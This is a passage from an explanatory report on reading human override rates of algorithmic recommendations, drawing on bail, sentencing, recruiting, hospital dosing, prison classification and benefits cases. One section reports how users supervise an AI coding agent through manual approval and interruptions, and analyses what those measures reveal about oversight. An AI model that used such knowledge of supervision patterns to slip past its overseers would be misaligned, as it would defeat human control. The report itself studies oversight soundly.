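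Blind re-review works best when the file contains everything the reviewer knew. That was nearly true of the bail judges, who usually decided from a written report before the hearing. It is less true of a caseworker who spoke to an applicant and learned that her payslips were out of date. Assessors who see only the payslips will mark a well-informed override as an error. Reviewers should record new facts as they learn them, separately from their conclusions, so that assessors can see the facts without seeing the decision.

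## Interpreting a rise or fall over time

A falling override rate can mean that the algorithm has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking it. Suppose an algorithm is wrong in 10% of cases, and its reviewers override 80% of the wrong recommendations and 2% of the right ones, for an override rate of 9.8%. If the rate is below 4% a year later, either of the changes in the table could be the reason.

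| | Error rate (e) | Catch rate (c) | Needless-override rate (f) | Override rate (r) | Errors that reviewers miss, as a share of all cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 10% | 80% | 2% | 9.8% | 2% |
| The algorithm improves | 2% | 80% | 2% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Reviewers stop looking | 10% | 20% | 2% | 3.8% | 8% |

Few logs are large enough to distinguish 3.6% from 3.8%, but the inattentive reviewers miss 20 times as many errors.

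A rise is just as ambiguous. If the algorithm's error rate doubles to 20% and reviewers behave as before, the override rate rises to 17.6%. If the algorithm stays the same but reviewers start to override 10% of its correct recommendations, the override rate rises to 17%, and reviewers now introduce mistakes in 9% of all cases.

The override rate can stay nearly constant while many more errors are missed. If the error rate doubles from 10% to 20% and the catch rate halves from 80% to 40%, the override rate falls only from 9.8% to 9.6%, but the share of cases with a missed error rises from 2% to 12%.

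### What each cause would do to the records

Many other things can change an override rate. Most of them also affect other records, and the timing often helps to identify the cause.

| Cause | When the rate should change | What else to look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model update | On the release date, for all reviewers | The software gives different scores to the same old files |
| Model decay (the world changes and the model doesn't) | Gradually | More errors in recent cases, but the same scores for old files |
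| New kinds of case | When those cases start to arrive | A different mix of files, with steady override rates for the familiar kinds |
| Moved threshold | On the date of the change | The same scores, but more or fewer recommendations to refuse |
| New screen or approval rule | On the date of the change | The same recommendations, but different review times or more edits to the inputs |
| Staff turnover | As people leave and join | Steady rates among the reviewers who stay |
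| Workload | As the backlog grows or shrinks | Less time per file when the office is busy |
| Learned trust or distrust | Gradually, or suddenly after a well-known mistake | Rates that change with the number of cases each reviewer has handled |

Staff turnover can have a large effect on an override rate. At the council that pays housing grants, two of the ten caseworkers overrode 40% of recommendations and the other eight overrode just under 9%. If those two left and their replacements behaved like the other eight, the council's rate would fall from 15% to about 9%, although nobody had changed how they worked. The council would still need to find out whether the two who left were its best reviewers or its worst. In *Overriding (In)justice*, an ethnographic study of the officers who administer pretrial risk assessments, Riley (2024) traces their overrides to personal and professional reasons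 as well as organisational ones. Replacing officers could therefore change a rate even if the rules stayed the same.

A new approval rule can change where disagreement appears in the log. If caseworkers need a supervisor's signature for each override, some may alter the application data until the software recommends what they want, as some Polish counsellors did. The override rate would then fall on the day the rule took effect, and edits to application data would rise.

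Heavy workloads and growing trust can both lead reviewers to spend less time on each file, but the effect of a heavy workload should reverse when the backlog clears. An analyst can test for growing trust by comparing people who started at different times. If reviewers typically override less after their first 500 cases, someone who joined in June should show the same decline five months after someone who joined in January, whereas a model update would affect both on the same day. New users may start out distrustful, which is why bank examiners expect some extra overrides after a lender adopts a new credit score.

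### Judges who returned to their old habits

In two American states, judges relied less on risk tools over time. One was Kentucky, where recommendations against money bail began in June 2011. The share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after risk assessments became mandatory, according to a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, reported in The Intercept (2020). By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson said that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

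Whether overrides rose or fell depends on the starting date. Suppose that before the reform, judges set money bail for 60% of the kind of defendants who would later get a recommendation against it. If the recommendation cut this share to 47%, and it then gradually rose to 54%, a report starting in late 2011 would show rising overrides. A report starting before the reform would show that judges still set money bail for these defendants less often than they used to.

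According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the overall release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose only from 63% to 67% after the assessment became mandatory. The median judge released only 37% of these defendants without money bail, and so overrode the default about two-thirds of the time. The overall release rate rose less than the rate of release without bail, partly because some defendants would have paid their bail and been released anyway.

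Stevenson's description suggests that judges gradually returned to their old habits, but the figures alone don't prove it, because the judges, the defendants and the tool could all have changed over four and a half years.

In 2002, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. If the score was below a cut-off, the state's sentencing guidelines recommended an alternative to jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges overrode this recommendation in 56% of cases and chose an alternative for 16% of the defendants whose scores were too high for the recommendation.

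The score still had some influence. Defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to be jailed than otherwise similar defendants just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. An agency could calculate this gap every year. If reviewers came to ignore the tool, the gap would shrink to zero, whereas the override rate could also change because the mix of defendants changed.

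Stevenson and Doleac found that judges appeared to use the scores less over time, and inferred that judges did not find them useful. Judges may instead have increasingly disagreed with the factors that raised the score. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more previous adult incarcerations added only nine, but judges tended to be lenient with defendants under 23. If this disagreement explains the decline in use, the decline should be steepest for young defendants.

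A tool can also fall out of use without any overrides. Only about 70% of the Virginia defendants who seemed eligible for the nonviolent score received one. Some of the rest were not eligible, but courts also skipped required assessments, reportedly more often when a plea agreement had already fixed the sentence. Suppose judges override 56 of 100 recommendations, and court staff then stop calculating the score in 30 of those 56 cases. The override rate falls to 26 out of 70, or 37%, even though the tool now has less influence. An analyst should therefore check whether the number of recommendations has changed.

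Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from a wider review that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Kentucky's experience suggests that an evaluation covering only the first few months could overstate even these modest effects.

### Better advice and less effort

Improving the algorithm can cause reviewers to check less. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this with 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a certain level. The applicants' real test scores supplied the correct answers. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with recommendations that were right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time. They knew how accurate their AI was and received feedback on their first 12 decisions.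 The table gives adjusted estimates for the other 32 decisions, excluding 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| Accuracy of the AI | Override rate | Accuracy of the recruiters | Seconds per application |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 |
| About 75% | 47% | 75% | 30 |
| About 85% | 26% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 15% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 85% AI overrode it about half as often as those with the 75% AI, and spent 11 seconds less on each application. But recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so the difference may be better explained by the weaker AI making people work harder than by the better one making them less attentive.

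Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters did better with the weaker AI, but the evidence is limited. The share of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. The difference is larger on a ten-point scale that also reflects recruiters' confidence, but it is only borderline statistically significant. Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI were right 74% of the time, and would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted all its recommendations. Their overrides did more harm than good, so checking less was not their only problem.

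The figures imply that recruiters caught about 95% of the weaker AI's errors and 52% of the better AI's. The 95% seems too high for people who were right only 72% of the time on their own, so the study may not count every matching decision as "following" the AI. Still, a lower catch rate with the better AI would fit the shorter review times.

The experiment compared different people using different tools, rather than following the same people through an upgrade. Staff who don't know that their software has improved would have less reason to relax. But if they do relax, they can miss more errors even though the software makes fewer. In the example at the start, reviewers missed errors in 2% of cases. If the algorithm's error rate fell from 10% to 5% and the share of errors they caught fell from 80% to 20%, they would miss errors in 4% of cases. If the error rate fell to 2% and they still caught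 only 20% of errors, they would miss errors in 1.6% of cases, so a large enough improvement outweighs even a severe loss of attention.

Spending less time isn't always a sign of worse review. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 33 seconds per application on the first 16 applications and 28 seconds on the last 16. They stayed about three percentage points more accurate than recruiters without AI, so they may simply have become more efficient.

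### How people supervise AI agents as they gain experience

The user of an AI agent can approve each step of its work, such as editing a file or running code, or let it work unattended. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

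These trends are compatible because people can stop a mistake either by reviewing actions before they run or by interrupting the agent. Someone who reviews each action can reject a bad command and so rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who has switched on automatic approval has to watch the work and interrupt when something goes wrong.

This could explain the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve actions by hand and 21% when approval is automatic. If 20% of turns have automatic approval, the overall interruption rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21%, or 5%. If 40% do, it is 9%. The rate nearly doubles even though users are no more vigilant in either mode. A manager who saw only one of these changes might mistake the increase in automatic approval for a collapse in oversight, or the increase in interruptions for an improvement.

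Anthropic interprets the pattern as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent. That is plausible, but an interruption rate doesn't measure how many of the agent's mistakes users catch. Many interruptions also aren't objections. When Anthropic had Claude classify them, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that automatic approval is off by default, so some new users may not have changed the setting yet. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been unusually trusting from the start. Following the same users over time would help separate the effects of experience from those of selection.

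Anthropic staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The fall is therefore more likely to reflect a better agent or more skilful users than less careful oversight, although the evidence is weaker because Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

Anthropic found that the longest turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so better models probably weren't the only cause. The longest turns became somewhat shorter from mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

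### Diagnosing a change

An organisation should first find when the rate changed by plotting overrides by week or month, separately for each direction of override and each reviewer. With 1,000 recommendations a month, an office whose true override rate is 9.8% will usually record between 8% and 12%, so a month at 4% stands out. With only 100 recommendations a month, the usual range is about 4% to 16%, and the office would need several months of data to detect the same drop. The organisation should also be wary of searching a long series for the biggest drop, since random variation alone will produce one.

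The next step is to compare the date with a log of other changes, including software versions, thresholds, screen designs, approval rules, staff movements and the size of the backlog. Anything that happened after the rate began to move can't have been the original cause. If the office introduced a new model and a new approval rule in the same week, it can't separate their effects by date. It can avoid this problem by introducing each change to half of its teams first and comparing them with the other half.

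The analyst should then standardise both periods to the same mix of cases. If the fall disappears, it came from a change in the cases. Repeating the comparison with only the reviewers who worked in both periods tests in the same way whether the fall came from a change in staff.

If the fall is still there, the office needs to measure the algorithm's error rate again. Checking only the overrides would reveal little, because the share that are correct drops substantially under either explanation. In the opening example, it falls from 82% to 45% if the algorithm improves and to 53% if reviewers stop looking. The accepted recommendations are much more informative. In a random sample of 300, assessors would expect to find about one error if the algorithm had improved and about 25 if reviewers had stopped looking. They should apply the same standard as in the earlier audit, and re-assess some of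 its files to check whether they have become stricter or more lenient.

Finally, the office can reuse a fixed set of old cases whose right answers it knows. Running the current software on them shows whether the software has changed. To find out whether the reviewers have changed, the office can mix the same cases, with their original recommendations, into the reviewers' ordinary work, leaving out any that a reviewer might remember. Suppose 40 of 200 old recommendations were wrong, and reviewers originally caught 32 of them. A drop to 8 would clearly show that they are checking less well, but a drop to 28 could be due to chance.

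Software that nobody has updated will give the same answers to old cases as before, so rerunning those cases can't reveal model decay. The office should therefore compare the result with the error rate in its recent sample. If the software's error rate is unchanged on the old cases but higher on new ones, the cases have changed and the model needs updating.

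## Why no override rate is good in itself

The best override rate depends on how often the algorithm errs, how well reviewers can tell when it is wrong, and how much harm each kind of mistake does. A reviewer who is equally skilled at two tasks may do best to override nothing in one and a fifth of recommendations in the other.

### When a reviewer should override

Suppose a hospital pharmacist checks doses that software recommends. Accepting a wrong dose is a missed error, which costs M. Overriding a right dose is a needless override, which costs N. Let p be the chance that a particular dose is wrong, given everything the pharmacist can see. Accepting the dose then has an expected cost of p × M. Overriding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × N, assuming that she always corrects a wrong dose when she overrides it. She should override when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × N, which is the same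 as:

p > N / (N + M)

If a missed error and a needless override are equally bad, she should override only doses that are more likely wrong than right. If a missed error is nine times as bad, she should override any dose with more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

Her only clue is a blood test result that looks out of line with the dose. She sees such a result with 60% of wrong doses and 10% of right ones. The table shows how she does on three tasks.

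| Task | Error rate (e) | Cost of a missed error compared with a needless override | Override if the chance of error exceeds | Chance of error with the sign | Chance of error without it | Best override rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild painkiller, adults | 5% | Equal | 50% | 24% | 2% | 0% |
| Blood thinner, adults | 5% | Nine times | 10% | 24% | 2% | 12.5% |
| Mild painkiller, children | 20% | Equal | 50% | 60% | 10% | 20% |

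For adults, 50 of every 1,000 doses are wrong. The warning sign appears with 30 of the wrong doses and 95 of the 950 right ones, so it is correct 24% of the time. If the pharmacist overrode all 125 painkiller doses that come with the sign, she would correct 30 and spoil 95, and the number of wrong doses would rise from 50 to 115, so she does better to accept every dose.

With the blood thinner, overriding the same 125 doses is worthwhile. If a needless override counts as 1 and a missed error as 9, accepting every dose gives a total of 450, while overriding every dose with the sign gives 275. The software makes more mistakes with children's doses, so a dose with the same sign is wrong more often than not. Overriding the 200 of 1,000 doses that have the sign reduces the number of wrong doses from 200 to 160.

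*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight using signal detection theory, which expresses the same rule in terms of the strength of the evidence. The warning sign is six times as likely with a wrong dose as with a right one. An override is justified only if this ratio exceeds (1 − e)/e × N/M, which is 19 for the adult painkiller, about 2 for the blood thinner and 4 for the children's painkiller.

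The best override rate depends on how much worse a missed error is than a needless override. For adults, the best rate is zero until a missed error is about three times as bad, and then 12.5%. Above about 43 times, the pharmacist should override even the doses without a warning sign, so the best rate is 100% and the hospital should stop using the software for that drug.

The adult painkiller is a counterexample to Ghanem's claim that someone who never overrides an imperfect machine is not reviewing. The pharmacist could study every blood test and still be right to accept every dose. But her checks would change nothing, so the hospital should either give her other work or find her a better way to spot wrong doses. Suppose she could also see when the software had used an outdated body weight, which happened with 20% of wrong doses and 0.5% of right ones. A dose based on an outdated weight would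 have a 68% chance of being wrong, and her best override rate would rise from zero to about 1.5%.

### Reasons other than accuracy

Like sentencing judges, some other reviewers have aims that an algorithm leaves out. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, identify nine roles that lawmakers might want a person to play in an algorithmic decision, and several have little to do with accuracy. One is to adapt a general recommendation to an individual. Software may estimate the risk of a treatment on the assumption that doctors can give a blood transfusion if something goes wrong. That assumption is reasonable for most patients but not for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, so the doctor should adjust the estimate or choose another treatment.

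The law can also require an override. Software might correctly predict that a tenant will fall behind on rent again, but the council still has a legal duty to house her children. In another case, a caseworker might show mercy to a man who missed a deadline because his wife had just died, even though the rules allow a refusal.

How often officials should make such exceptions is a political and moral question. Green explains that officials who deal directly with the public must apply the same rules to everyone and also respond to individual circumstances, and that these goals conflict. Crootof and colleagues warn that officials who tailor every decision lose the fairness of treating like cases alike. The right number of exceptions also changes with events. After a flood, a council might reasonably excuse hundreds of late applications that it would have refused a month earlier.

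People can serve some purposes without overriding anything. A caseworker who hears an applicant's story and explains a refusal may make the decision more respectful and easier to challenge, even if she agrees with the software and the log records only that she accepted its recommendation.

### Powers that people rarely use

Some powers to intervene are valuable even if they are rarely used. A pilot who can take over from a faulty autopilot may never need to do so. If benefits software makes 250,000 sound recommendations and then starts refusing everyone because of a corrupted file, a supervisor who can stop it within minutes is worth having, even though her override rate was zero until then.

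Whether an unused override power counts as effective oversight depends on the definition. The EDPS defines effective oversight as involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", which is hard to demonstrate if nobody has used the power. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, an emergency stop can be effective even if nobody has used it, provided it would work in an emergency.

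That proviso is the best reason to be suspicious of an override power that nobody uses. Gaube and colleagues point out that an overseer needs to understand when to act and have enough control to do it. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, distinguishes substantive review from ceremonial sign-off, and notes that the right to override depends on an institution's willingness to accept the consequences. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many overseers are there mainly to show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation.

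A small personal deterrent can be enough to stop overrides. Suppose each blood thinner override means an unpleasant conversation with a manager, which the pharmacist minds twice as much as a needless override. She now compares 9p with (1 − p) + 2, so she overrides only if the chance of error is above 30%. Even when the warning sign is present, the chance is only 24%, so her override rate falls from 12.5% to zero. Her authority and skill are unchanged, but patients lose the protection her overrides gave them.

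An organisation can check whether an unused power to override is real. It can run an unannounced drill, as long as nobody gets hurt if the reviewer fails. It can also look at what happened to people who objected in the past, including whether managers reversed their decisions or marked them down for being slow. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding not harm anyone's career in workplaces that measure staff by throughput. Skills also fade without use, so Ghanem wants reviewers to practise the task regularly without the machine.

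### The 5% to 15% range in prison classification

American prisons have long had an expected range for override rates. Staff use a scoring form to assign each prisoner a custody level, such as minimum, medium or maximum, which determines where the prisoner lives and how closely they are supervised. Staff can override the score when it misses something important, such as unusually good behaviour during an earlier sentence.

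*Objective Prison Classification* (Hardyman and Austin, 2021), a guide funded by the US National Institute of Corrections, gives a "general standard" of discretionary overrides in 5% to 15% of cases. About half should raise the custody level and half should lower it. Hardyman and Austin caution against high rates because misused overrides can make decisions inconsistent, and against low rates because staff who rarely override may not be exercising professional judgment.

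These reasons support having some overrides but not too many. They would support a range of 2% to 10% or 10% to 30% just as well, and the guide cites no study for its figures. The range goes back at least to *Objective Jail Classification Systems* (Austin, 1998), an earlier guide for the same institute by one of the same authors. That guide also gives no evidence for the range, and elsewhere it lists "minimizing overrides" among the features of a good system.

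Little evidence was available when the range emerged. In 1992, Alexander and Austin's *Handbook for Evaluating Objective Prison Classification Systems* described the scoring systems as "untested and in their infancy". A national survey for the handbook found that only 19 jurisdictions had formally evaluated theirs in the previous five years. The range may summarise what Austin saw in the prisons and jails he advised. If so, it usefully describes ordinary practice, but it doesn't show that prisons within the range were safer or fairer than others.

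The range also applies only to discretionary overrides. Many systems have mandatory ones too, such as a rule that nobody convicted of homicide can go to minimum custody. The UNM Institute for Social Research's *Snapshot analysis of the New Mexico Corrections Department's prison population* reports that in February 2024, scores put 65% of one group of 688 prisoners in the lowest of four levels, but only 4% were there. Overrides must therefore have moved at least 60% of the group. A fair comparison with the 15% limit requires knowing how many of those moves were mandatory.

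Even discretionary overrides may have little to do with whether the score was right. North Carolina Department of Public Safety policy allows overrides for physical and mental health. New Jersey's *N.J. Admin. Code § 10A:9-2.14* has separate codes for a prisoner's best interests and for a short time left to serve. *NDCS Classification Final Report* (Hamilton and Kigerl, 2016) reports that staff in Nebraska said they often overrode scores because of bed space or access to programmes. Closing a wing could therefore be enough to move a prison's override rate outside the range.

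### Ranges as prompts and as pass marks

An expected range of override rates helps a regulator decide where to look. Hardyman and Austin list high override rates among the problems that have led prisons to reassess their scoring systems, and a very low rate limits the share of errors that reviewers can have caught. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a dilemma between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and empirical tests, which take a lot of resources. The regulator can use the range to direct empirical tests to the offices with the most unusual rates. It should also test some offices with ordinary rates, because review can be poor even when the override rate is normal.

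An organisation can calculate a better range for its override rate from its own audits than it could borrow from prisons, because the error rate, catch rate and needless-override rate together give the override rate to expect. If the expected rate is 10.5% and there are 1,000 recommendations a month, random variation will usually leave the monthly rate between about 8.6% and 12.4%. A month outside that range is worth investigating, and the organisation should recalculate the range whenever the software or the cases change.

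Using a range as a pass mark is much riskier. The Texas Commission on Jail Standards' *Monthly Classification Audit Log* (2019) counts a jail's override rate as acceptable if it is below 15% of the population. This omits the range's lower limit, so a jail whose staff never override anything would pass. The form also doesn't separate mandatory overrides from discretionary ones, so strict rules could cause a jail to fail.

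Restoring the lower limit would create a different problem. The pharmacist's best override rates are 0%, 12.5% and 20%, and only the 12.5% rate, for the blood thinner, is between 5% and 15%. The table shows what would happen if the hospital made her stay within that range on the other two tasks.

| Task | Wrong doses per 1,000 at the best override rate | Wrong doses per 1,000 if she must stay within 5% to 15% |
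| --- | --- | --- |
| Mild painkiller, adults | 50 (overriding 0%) | 76 (overriding 5%) |
| Mild painkiller, children | 160 (overriding 20%) | 170 (overriding 15%) |

These figures assume that she still overrides only doses with the warning sign. If she met the 5% minimum by overriding adult doses at random, about 95 doses would be wrong, nearly twice as many as if she had accepted everything. She could also meet it by making trivial changes, if the hospital counts those as overrides. Neither method requires better judgment, but an inspector who saw only the rate would record an improvement.

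The 10% limit that lenders attribute to bank examiners has the same weakness. Any range set for bail judges would have it too, because skilled and unskilled judges had similar override rates.

Fixed limits on overrides do the most damage when an algorithm is very inaccurate. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a system Michigan used to accuse people of unemployment fraud. A later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong. If reviewers could have overridden at most 15 of every 100 accusations, at least 78 false ones would have remained. Human review did not guarantee accuracy, since 44% of the accusations that a person had reviewed were also wrong.

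### Evidence to report beside the rate

An organisation that wants to show its reviewers are doing a good job should publish the override rate with the algorithm's audited error rate, the case mix, the share of sampled overrides and acceptances that were correct, and the reasons for overrides. Review times and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, both of which Ghanem recommends recording, are also useful evidence.

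The error rate needs a stated standard, especially when the question is fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of hiring software that selects four of ten men and three of ten women for interview. Women's selection rate is 75% of men's, which might count as unfair under a limit set by the software's provider. But selecting one more woman would make the rates equal, and the overseer or a supervisor must often decide whether the gap is really unfair.

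Reasons for overrides help readers distinguish corrections from exceptions. If a caseworker overrides a refusal because the software used the wrong income, an assessor can check the income. If she does so out of mercy, the assessor should check whether the rules allowed it and whether other applicants in similar trouble got the same treatment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking reviewers to give reasons when they agree, too. This removes an incentive to agree just to avoid paperwork, though reviewers may start pasting in the same sentence every time.

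The council that pays housing grants could report the following:

Caseworkers overrode 120 of the software's 800 recommendations (15%). The rate was 8% for 600 routine applications and 36% for 200 complex ones. Caseworkers cited new information for 70 overrides, hardship for 30 and a legal duty for 20. Independent assessors, who did not see the earlier decisions, re-decided 60 of the overridden cases and agreed with the caseworker in 45. They also re-decided 100 cases where a caseworker had opened the file and agreed with the software, and 100 where nobody had opened it. They disagreed with the software's recommendation in 10 of the opened cases and 20 of the unopened ones.

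Scaled up, these samples suggest that about 190 of the 800 recommendations were wrong, or 24%. Caseworkers corrected about 90 of them and made about 30 needless overrides, so review reduced wrong decisions from about 190 to 130. About 64 of the 100 uncorrected errors were in files that nobody had opened. The council would therefore gain more from getting those files read than from setting a target for its override rate.
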